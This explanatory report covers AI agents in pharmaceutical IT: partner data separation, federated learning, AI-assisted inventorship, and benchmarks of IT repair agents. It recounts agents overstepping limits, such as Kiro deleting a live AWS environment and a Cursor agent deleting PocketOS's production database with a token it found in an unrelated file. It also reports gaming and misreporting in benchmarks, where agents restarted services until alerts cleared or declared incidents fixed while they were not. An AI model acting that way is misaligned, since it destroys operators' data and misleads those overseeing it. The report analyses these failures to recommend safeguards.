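Business secrets are vulnerable in the same way. A drug company may work with two biotech firms under agreements that forbid using one firm's data in the other's project. A chemist who works on both projects can read both sets of files. If the chemist's AI agent remembers earlier sessions, it may suggest a chemical group for the second project because that group worked in the first, and the chemist may not recognise where the idea came from.

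Checking each request separately can't catch a dangerous combination of sources. One remedy is to label sources that must stay apart and block a session that has opened one from opening the other. The agent's memory needs the same labels, or it will carry the data into later sessions. These blocks will sometimes stop harmless work, so a data owner should be able to approve a particular combination for a particular purpose. The labels also depend on someone having identified the dangerous pairs in advance, which is difficult in a company with thousands of databases.

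### Sharing a model without pooling the data

Drug companies have good reasons to share data despite these risks. The MAGI study showed how badly a design agent can do when its scoring models have too few relevant examples, and a small biotech firm may have only a few hundred compounds of its own. Eli Lilly's TuneLab is one solution. Lilly said in September 2025 that it would give selected biotech firms access to drug-discovery models trained on its own research data, which it estimated had cost more than $1 billion to obtain. In return, the firms contribute to further training. A third party hosts the platform, and Lilly says that neither side directly exposes its proprietary data to the other.

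TuneLab does this through federated learning. Each participant receives a copy of the model, trains it on data that stays on its own systems, and sends back the changed settings. A central server combines them into a new shared model and distributes it for another round. In the standard method, federated averaging, the server gives each participant a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

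$$w = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \cdots + n_K w_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \cdots + n_K}$$

Here $w_k$ is the value participant $k$ obtained for one of the model's settings, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $K$ is the number of participants. If a large company with 9,000 compounds gets 0.50 and a biotech firm with 1,000 gets 0.70, the shared value is 0.52.

Averaging does not protect the firm's setting when there are only two participants. If the large company knows the two totals, it can subtract its own part and recover the firm's 0.70 exactly. A larger group makes this much harder, especially if encryption prevents the server from seeing individual contributions. The participants share settings rather than compounds, but in other fields researchers have reconstructed training examples from such updates, and it is sometimes possible to tell whether a particular molecule was in the training data.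 Adding random noise to the updates reduces the risk but also reduces accuracy somewhat.

There is reasonable evidence that the general approach works. In MELLODDY, an earlier European project, ten drug companies trained models together on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements without pooling them. The benefits were largest for predictions of safety and of how the body handles a drug, which are useful in almost every project. In TuneLab, by contrast, one company, Lilly, supplies the starting models and chooses who takes part. A firm whose chemistry is unlike Lilly's should test the models on its own recent compounds before relying on them.

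Federated learning protects the data used for training, but it doesn't cover everything an agent does with the finished model. If a biotech firm's agent sends a new structure to an outside chatbot for comment and then to TuneLab for a prediction, the chatbot's supplier still receives the structure.

### Who gets the credit and the patent

In science, credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, though dated notebooks can persuade colleagues that another group made the same finding independently. For patents, the United States has since 2013 generally given priority to the first inventor to file, so four years of unpublished work would not by itself give the Copenhagen team a better claim than Anthropic. If Anthropic applied for a patent and the team believed the idea had come from them, the team could start a derivation proceeding at the US patent office. They would have to show that they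 conceived the invention first and communicated it to the named inventors. Whether typing it into those inventors' AI system counts as communication would be a new and awkward question.

A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a human being, so an AI system can't be one. The patent office's guidance of February 2024 required a person to have made a significant contribution to an AI-assisted invention, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary test of conception, under which the inventor must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The joint-inventor test now applies only when two or more people worked on the invention.

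This is simpler in principle, but it leaves a difficult case for drug design. For a new compound, courts have usually required the inventor to have in mind both its structure and a way to make it. A chemist who writes a target profile for an agent like MAGI has only described a goal, which is not enough. A chemist who takes one of the agent's molecules and replaces a ring to avoid a toxic by-product has a good claim to have invented the new version. Someone who picks the third molecule on the list and orders it has a much weaker claim, and the guidance does not explain how to treat it. If no person conceived the compound, the company may have no valid patent on it, even if the drug is useful.

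Companies therefore have reason to play down human involvement in publicity and to emphasize it in patent applications. Anthropic's announcement describes its scientists' involvement as "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", which is impressive in a blog post but could help a rival in a patent dispute. The problem may not arise for ART itself, because naturally occurring DNA is not patentable in the United States and an invention also needs a known use. Whoever works out what ART does and turns it into a tool could have a stronger claim to a patent than whoever first noticed the repeats.

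To show who conceived what, a company needs records made at the time:

- the prompts and target profiles, with the names of the people who wrote them;
- the agent's proposals exactly as it returned them, before anyone edited them;
- each person's changes and choices, with a short explanation of the reasons;
- the data the agent could read, including anything that belongs to a partner;
- the model and version that produced each answer.

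The last item isn't always obvious, because Anthropic says a different Claude model may handle some sensitive life-science requests. The unedited proposals matter most, because a patent dispute could depend on a detail like the choice of dose in the TEMPO project, which the published documents don't explain.

Keeping these records conflicts with short retention limits, because the logs needed to prove a chemist's contribution also contain the company's secrets. The company can resolve most of the conflict by saving the records on its own systems before the supplier deletes its copy. It should then keep them out of the agents' retrieval indexes, so that a search for one project doesn't turn up the reasoning behind another.

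## Two production failures: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a live system while trying to fix it. Four months later, another agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Drug companies rent the same kinds of cloud services and can use the same coding agents.

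### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in mainland China. The failure got little attention until February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account based on four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, carry out certain changes. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

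An environment is the collection of servers, settings and permissions in which a program runs. Deleting and rebuilding one is an ordinary repair, because engineers usually keep the build instructions in a file and can run them again. The interruption doesn't matter in a test system, but in a production system customers lose the service until the new environment works. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies the operation as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds environments from such files, but gives no source for this.

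Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report, blaming a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job.

| | Financial Times report | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error: the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
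| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The same thing could happen with any tool or by hand |
| Approval | The engineer did not need a second person's approval | Kiro asks its user for authorisation by default |
| Second event | Another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer, played a part in a second outage | No second event affected AWS |

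The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So there was a second event, and the dispute is about which part of the company it belongs to.

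Quinn says Cost Explorer failed across AWS's entire mainland China operation, which has two regions, while Amazon says the failure affected one of them. Both could be right if the service runs in one region and serves both.

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" afterwards. The two it has made public are staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a second engineer to agree. It has not said whether the reviewer approves each change or only the access. The difference matters because an agent could take dozens of actions under a single access approval.

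### Testing "user error, not AI"

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role caused the outage, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was therefore "a coincidence".

The part about the role is almost certainly true. If Kiro had its operator's permissions, the operator could have given the same command. AWS had a similar failure in February 2017, when an engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended from S3, its storage service. This disrupted much of the web for several hours.

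But to call the AI's involvement a coincidence, Amazon also needs to show that a person with that role would have been about as likely to make the same choice. An engineer who knew the system was live would probably have tried a smaller repair first, but engineers under pressure sometimes choose badly, and nobody can say what this engineer would have done.

It is also unclear whether Kiro decided to delete the environment on its own. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure which actions it may take without asking. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer read a request to delete the environment and approved it. If the engineer had turned the requests off, the only human decision was to let Kiro act without approval. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that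 the requests were off. Amazon could settle this by publishing the sequence of requests and approvals.

Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if that is right, an agent can cause more failures than a person by taking more actions. If an engineer and an agent each make a destructive mistake once in 10,000 actions, and the agent takes 20 times as many actions, it will cause 20 times as many failures. A role that was tolerably safe for a person to use can therefore become dangerous when an agent uses it, even if the role itself hasn't changed.

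Neither answer settles who was responsible. The outage required both a role with excessive permissions and a decision to delete. The user was also an Amazon employee, using an Amazon tool under a role Amazon had set up and a process it had designed. Amazon is accountable to its customers either way. The distinction between user error and AI error matters to Amazon mainly because it sells Kiro to other companies.

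Peer review is a standard remedy for human mistakes, so The Decoder is not quite fair to argue that adding safeguards afterwards is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. But AWS treated the typing mistake behind the 2017 S3 failure as a weakness in the tool. It changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and could not take a system below its minimum capacity. By the same standard, Amazon should ask why Kiro could delete a live environment so easily, regardless of who configured the role.

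Amazon made a similar defence in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen internal documents linking a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. Fortune (2026) reports that the newspaper later said someone had removed the reference to AI before a staff meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

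"User error" describes that incident better, since the AI gave advice and the engineer acted on it. But the AI's wrong answer contributed to the incident, and the engineer's involvement did not prevent it. Amazon conceded that its systems had allowed the mistake to have a "broader impact than it should have".

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the failure went as follows:

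1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway one request containing the token, the volume's ID and the command to delete it.
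5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, a word that also appeared in several headlines. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible account from the session record even when that account doesn't match what led to the action. The listed rules are better evidence of what the agent had been instructed to do, and Crane says they are consistent with Cursor's rules and his own.

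The agent had one rule against guessing and another against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, did not literally cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but as Crane argues, an instruction can't enforce a limit.

### Which credential the agent found

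The agent reached the database with a Railway token it had found, not with an AWS key, as Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Abdelwahab, in Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce the same request, which went to Railway's address with a Railway command, so an AWS key would not have worked.

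Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says every Railway token in effect gives full access and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

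A narrower token of the kind Abdelwahab describes might not have saved the database. Workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, but Crane needed to limit what it could do. Custom domains matter mostly for live systems, so a token restricted to the production environment could have suited his purpose and still let the agent delete the production volume. The agent's request would have failed if the token could only manage domains.

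### What Railway recovered

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on Sunday and that his team restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete.

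The backups had seemed lost because of how Railway stores them. A customer's own backups are snapshots of a volume. Railway describes them as incremental and "copy-on-write", so a snapshot shares unchanged data with the volume or other snapshots instead of holding a full copy. This saves space, but Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. Abdelwahab says the agent's request made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which kind of backup Railway used for the recovery.

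A backup protects against deletion only if the credential that can delete the original can't also delete the backup. Storing the backup at another site is not enough if one account controls both. PocketOS had only two backups that met this condition, a three-month-old copy and one that Railway ran and Crane apparently did not know about.

Other customers can't count on the same recovery. A later user, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery when asking for help in a Railway forum post, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the user had made or enabled backups. Railway advises customers with production databases to set up backups and practice restoring them. Such practice at PocketOS could have revealed that its newest independent copy was three months old.

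Railway has since changed its API, which programs use to send it requests. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did, and customers can cancel them during that time. Railway also delays the deletion of backups and is reconsidering how it explains token permissions. The 48-hour delay would not have helped the later customer, whose command removed the contents of a database but left the volume in place.

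### Inherited and discovered credentials

Kiro reportedly used an inherited credential, one an agent receives from the person running it. The PocketOS agent used a discovered credential, one it found while working.

| | AWS | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Inherited from the engineer | Discovered in an unrelated file |
| Reach | Broader than Amazon expected | The whole Railway account |
| Approval | No second person required | No confirmation step at Railway |
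| Backups | No reported loss of data | Snapshots deleted with the volume, but Railway could still recover the data |
| Time to delete | Not public | Nine seconds |
| Time to restore | 13 hours | About two days |

A company can determine in advance what an agent could do with an inherited credential by listing the permissions attached to the role. It can then give the agent a separate role with fewer permissions than its operator has. This is ordinary least privilege, and an access review should reveal a role that is too broad.

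Credentials that an agent discovers are harder to manage because its effective autonomy depends on every password and token in the files it can open. A review of the accounts assigned to the PocketOS agent might have found nothing wrong. A drug company could have the same problem with an old script that copies results from a laboratory instrument to an archive. If the script contains a password that also allows deletion, any agent that can read the script can delete the archive.

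The company can search its files for stored credentials and replace them with a system that issues short-lived ones on request. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that contains only the files for the task and can connect only to approved addresses. At PocketOS, removing the token or blocking the connection to Railway would have stopped the agent. The sandbox protects better against mistakes, because a search can miss a credential and the agent may need only one to cause damage.

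### Which controls would have stopped each failure

The simplest control for AWS would have been to give Kiro a role without permission to delete production environments. Kiro's request would then have failed, whatever the reason for it. If Quinn is right about CloudFormation, AWS also had termination protection available, a setting that blocks the deletion of an environment until someone turns it off. This protection helps only if the agent's role can't change the setting.

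Two-person approval, in which one person proposes a change and another approves it, would probably have worked as well. An agent and its operator should count as one person, because otherwise an engineer could approve work the agent did in the engineer's name. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that neither people nor AI should have that much access to production without peer review.

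The rule also works only if people follow it in their daily work. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Reviewers might also miss a dangerous change.

An approval rule inside PocketOS would not have been enough, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway and would have bypassed any review that PocketOS applied to its own code. Railway, where the deletion took place, had to require the approval. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. Typing the name would make a hurried person stop and think, but an agent can type it too. A text message would work if the agent had no access to the phone.

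The 48-hour delay is probably the best general safeguard for this kind of deletion. Without it, a human on the loop would have made no difference, because nobody can intervene in nine seconds. The delay gives people two days to notice, and at PocketOS the damage was obvious within minutes. It also avoids asking someone to approve every deletion, most of which are harmless. It is less useful for a file that nobody opens for a month, and it doesn't suit data that a company must legally erase at once.

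Some of these controls would have helped in only one of the failures. A narrower role for Kiro would have prevented the AWS outage, but narrowing the PocketOS agent's assigned permissions would not have affected the token in the file. Separate backups would have saved PocketOS most of the weekend it lost, but they would not have kept Cost Explorer running.

In GxP work, a drug company would also have to show that a rebuilt environment matches the one it validated, or check a restored database for missing records.

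### Who bore the loss

Amazon's outage mainly hurt Amazon itself, though customers in China went without a spending report. The PocketOS deletion hurt Crane's company and rental businesses that had not chosen to use Cursor or Railway. Railway restored their data, but they had already spent a weekend working without it. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. At the time of the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

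The contracts favour the suppliers. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users who turn on automatic code execution responsible for "all risks", including outages and data loss. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned it on, but this may not matter much, because Cursor had already added a warning that users bear all risks of using its suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such terms, the version of the terms in force from 13 January 2026 also made users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on those suggestions.

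Railway limits its warranties and caps the damages it will pay. Its databases come without a service-level agreement, a promise about availability, unless a customer arranges one. Courts don't enforce every such limit, and the rules vary by country and state, but a small customer would start from a weak position. A large drug company can negotiate, and it should ask for a guaranteed recovery time and a delay on deletions as well as compensation, because a refund of its fees would not replace lost trial data.

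Product liability law offers PocketOS little more. It lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product even if they have no contract with the maker and can't prove negligence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers the destruction of data. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Both rules would bar a claim by a company like PocketOS even if the directive had applied in April.

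Product liability in the United States is mostly governed by state law. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and many apply the economic loss rule, which generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. What a business like PocketOS could recover would therefore generally depend on its suppliers' terms.

The law is more helpful when someone is physically hurt. If defective software corrupted a dosing record and injured a patient, the EU directive would let the patient claim against the software's maker, and no contract between the maker and the drug company could remove that right. The patient would normally have to prove the defect and its link to the injury, although a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A hard case would be an agent that made a harmful choice while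 using a role with excessive permissions, because the maker could argue, much as Amazon did about Kiro, that the software worked as intended and the drug company had configured it badly.

### How common such failures are

Similar reports have continued. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In the incident covered by Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to a production server.

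The security company Cyera tried to count such incidents in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), starting with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. A Claude model sorted the reports, and staff reviewed the results. Cyera counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. The largest group in the category of real-world damage was deletion of data or code, with 65 incidents.

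These figures are useful as a collection of examples, but they can't show how often agents fail. Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its sources also over-represent dramatic failures and tools whose users report faults in public, while companies have good reason not to disclose their own failures. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that some kinds of incident are probably heavily underreported. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, but the number of people using coding agents and press interest in the agents' mistakes also grew.

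The three main categories also add up to 218 incidents, not the stated total of 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, which both Crane and Railway contradict. They repeat the claim of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial.

Public reports don't include the total number of actions that agents took, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. A company can collect this data for its own agents by logging every request to delete or overwrite something, and whether a person approved it, a control blocked it or someone later had to undo it. The blocked requests would be especially useful because they would show how often an agent had tried to delete or overwrite something before it succeeded.

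## Agents that diagnose and repair IT faults

The agent behind the AWS outage was reportedly fixing a fault when it deleted a live environment. Cloud providers also sell agents designed specifically to fix faults. A repair agent responds to an alert by looking for the cause, proposing a fix and, if it has permission, applying it. Test results have improved quickly since 2025, but agents that identify the fault correctly still often choose the wrong repair, change something they shouldn't or stop before the service has recovered.

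### One incident from alert to closure

A training exercise, Microsoft's *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, takes one incident through seven steps. A program that supplies a product catalogue suddenly starts returning errors because the account it runs under has an authorisation failure. A repair agent would handle it roughly like this:

1. Detect: an alert reports that requests to the catalogue are failing.
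2. Investigate: the agent reads the error logs, performance metrics, recent changes and the account's permissions.
3. Explain: it reports that the database is refusing the program's requests, and gives a missing permission as the likely cause.
4. Propose: it suggests restoring the permission.
5. Approve: a person looks at the evidence and accepts or rejects the fix.
6. Execute: the agent runs the command that restores the permission.
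7. Verify: it checks that requests succeed again before anyone closes the incident.

The agent only reads from the system until step 6, when it starts writing to it. Mistakes before then mostly waste time, but a mistake at step 6 can cause a second fault. Restarting a program also counts as writing, even though it leaves every setting as it was, because it interrupts users and erases anything held in memory, which may include evidence of the fault's cause.

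Most of an agent's work comes before its first attempt at a repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) counted about 19 to 28 read commands before that attempt. A company can therefore get a full diagnosis and a proposed fix from an agent with read-only access.

### The first tests and their successors

Two tests from early 2025, IBM's ITBench and Microsoft's AIOpsLab, set the pattern for later ones. Both run a demonstration application, such as an online shop, on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of servers. They then create a fault, give the agent tools to inspect and change the system, and check the result.

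In the first version of ITBench, 42 of the 94 scenarios involved keeping services running, and IBM based these on incidents in its own products. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) counted a repair as successful if the alert cleared. The best model, GPT-4o, diagnosed 13.8% of these scenarios correctly and repaired 11.4%. No model repaired any of the hardest ones. The preprint's summary said that agents "resolve" 13.8%, while the published version, which has 102 scenarios, gives 11.4%. These figures match the preprint's diagnosis and repair rates, so the original summary seems to have counted diagnoses as repairs.

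*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks: detecting a fault, locating it, finding its root cause and repairing it. Scoring each task separately helps show where an agent fails. But Clark and colleagues object that a real incident is one continuous process, in which early evidence and actions affect what happens later.

A cleared alert is also weak evidence that a fault has been repaired. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting programs in a loop until the alert cleared, without fixing the fault.

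Newer agents do far better on these problems. Clark and colleagues included 34 of them in SREGym, where Stratus, a specialist agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83%. A separate successor, ITBench-AA, tests only diagnosis and uses recorded data instead of a live system. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reported that leading models scored below 50% at the benchmark's launch in May, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* has since reached 56.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 13.8% because ITBench-AA is scored differently.

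### Finding the cause and choosing the repair

SREGym has 90 problems, including hardware faults and simultaneous failures. The agents correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of them and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one.

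An agent can restore service after a wrong diagnosis, either because it keeps watching the system and tries something else or because a familiar fix happens to work. But if the incident record lists the wrong cause, engineers may spend time preventing a fault that never happened, and the real one can return.

Every agent's diagnosis rate also fell when Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program crashing and restarting. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In another problem, a server intermittently failed to read from its disk. Stratus and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application's code in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk.

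In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) examined the step between diagnosis and repair in 302 incidents. The strongest LLM-based methods named the faulty service in 91% to nearly 100% of cases, but chose a valid recovery action in only 37% to 60%. Even when methods that proposed repairs had identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62% of the actions they chose were invalid. For example, a method might restart a service when the fix was to roll back a traffic rule.

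These figures depend on a prepared list of acceptable actions for each incident, so some of the "invalid" repairs might have worked. The gap between diagnosis and repair is still too large to ignore. A company that chooses a repair agent for its diagnosis score is judging it on the task that agents already do better, not on repair.

### Repairs that don't last, and changes nobody needed

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test of single incidents, ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, using two real business applications and a workplace chat system built for the test. To pass, a repair had to keep the service healthy for three minutes of fresh traffic, survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

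In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. In 782, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not last. In 756, the agent reported that it had finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. Some trials failed in more than one of these ways.

Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials but passed only 59% of them. In 340 of the failed trials, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because the fault had left a backlog or damaged records. Another 329 failed a safety check, most often because the agent moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time.

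Agents that made no further changes after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. The extra changes may not have caused the failures, since an agent is more likely to continue when it sees that the service is still unhealthy. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost.

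Few of these tests compare agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

Diagnosis and repair are much harder when several faults occur at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that looked after a live application for 90 minutes while about 60 faults came and went, with around six active at a time. The best method overall scored 41.3 out of 100, with most of its points coming from grouping alerts and locating faults. The best method at repair, a set of fixed rules with no LLM, repaired only 2.4% of the faults.

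The test conditions were severe. Each fault was removed after only 4 to 12 minutes, agents had less than two minutes per turn, and the researchers used cheaper models. An ordinary company would see a much higher repair rate. Comparing the agents with doing nothing is more useful than looking at the repair rate. One LLM-based method left users with about 50% more disruption than no intervention, while the best reduced disruption by 23%. One agent made 35% of its interventions outside the area the fault affected. A company testing a repair agent should also compare it with doing nothing, because some faults clear up without help.

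### What two products may do

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and the AWS DevOps Agent both investigate faults in cloud systems, and both can now make changes.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do unasked | Read anything its account can reach; in Autonomous mode, also make changes | Investigate with the read access it has been given |
| What needs permission | In Review mode, each command that changes Azure | Changes require an "action role" and a setting that enables them |
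| Whose identity it uses | Its own account, or an administrator's permissions for one action | A role that the customer assigns |
| What it records | Each result obtained with borrowed permissions names the person who granted them | Activity goes into a journal that can't be altered and into AWS's general activity log |

The Azure agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, and Microsoft says only its account's permissions limit it. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent must ask for approval first. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, and Autonomous mode for test systems and trusted recurring tasks. Microsoft says the run modes enforce approval for operations on Azure infrastructure, while other actions can follow the customer's response plan. A company therefore needs to check which of the agent's tools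 the approval step covers.

People have separate roles too. In an example from Microsoft, a junior engineer asks the agent to correct a faulty connection setting. The engineer's role allows requesting changes but not approving them, so the agent sends its plan to an administrator and makes the change once the administrator approves.

An agent whose account lacks a permission can ask an administrator to lend theirs for a single action. Microsoft says this can happen during autonomous incident response, when an agent with read-only access needs to make a repair, and that the result names the person who granted the temporary permissions. This is safer than giving the agent broad access permanently, but it makes the read-only limit less firm, because the limit then depends on administrators being willing to refuse requests, even when they are tired or working at night.

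The AWS agent could only read until 25 August 2026, when AWS let it change resources, as Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The customer must first register a role for these actions and then enable them, and the agent can never exceed the role's permissions. AWS says the agent also has internal limits that apply even if the role is too broad. These limits are a useful second barrier, but customers can't inspect them as easily as their own role, so the role should still be narrow. For agents activated through AWS Support, AWS lists both the journal and the general activity log.

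AWS warns that an agent with narrow read access may miss a root cause in supporting systems it can't see. For most IT faults, it makes sense to let the agent read widely but change very little, although research data may need tighter limits on reading as well.

### A full disk on a laboratory server

Suppose a server at a drug company stores the raw data from the quality-control laboratory's instruments. At 2 a.m., an alert shows that the server's 2,000 GB disk is 95% full. The instruments add 10 GB an hour, so the remaining 100 GB will last ten hours, after which the server may be unable to save new results.

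Some of the files are controlled records, which the company must keep complete and unaltered. They include the measurements that show whether a batch of medicine is good. An agent could consider three repairs:

| Repair | Can someone undo it? | Does it touch a controlled record? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old files | Only if a separate backup exists | It may, because an old file could be raw data or part of an audit trail |
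| Extend the storage | Partly, because cloud disks can usually grow but not shrink | No, although it changes the system's configuration |
| Fail over to a standby server | Usually, but someone must copy back anything recorded in the meantime | It may, if the latest results have not reached the standby |

Deleting files is fast and costs nothing, but it is the only one of the three that destroys data by design. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents a similar task, telling them that a database disk was 95% full and to clear whatever was taking up the most space. Some of the agents deleted a backup copy of the order records. They ran on small open models, and a stronger model might have been more careful. Still, a large, old file that no program has opened for months is an obvious candidate for deletion, whether it is a forgotten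 copy or a properly archived record.

Failing over to a standby server may not help, because a standby that mirrors the data has the same files and its disk may be nearly full too. If the standby runs five minutes behind, the last five minutes of results could also be missing when the instruments switch to it.

Extending the storage is the best immediate repair here. It leaves every file in place, and its main lasting drawback is a larger bill. It won't fix the underlying problem if, for example, a faulty program is filling the disk with error messages, so the agent should first find out which files are growing.

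The agent also has time to ask the laboratory's staff, because the disk will still have 40 GB free when they arrive at 8 a.m. If the instruments were adding 50 GB an hour, the disk would be full by 4 a.m., and the laboratory could lose results if the agent waited.

An agent's permission to act has to depend on the system and its data as well as the command. On a test server, the same extension would be routine, and an agent could reasonably do it unasked. The laboratory server is a validated system, so someone normally has to assess and approve a change to it first, even if the command is identical. Clearing a temporary folder is harmless on most web servers, but it could destroy results on a laboratory server if instruments leave them there for transfer.

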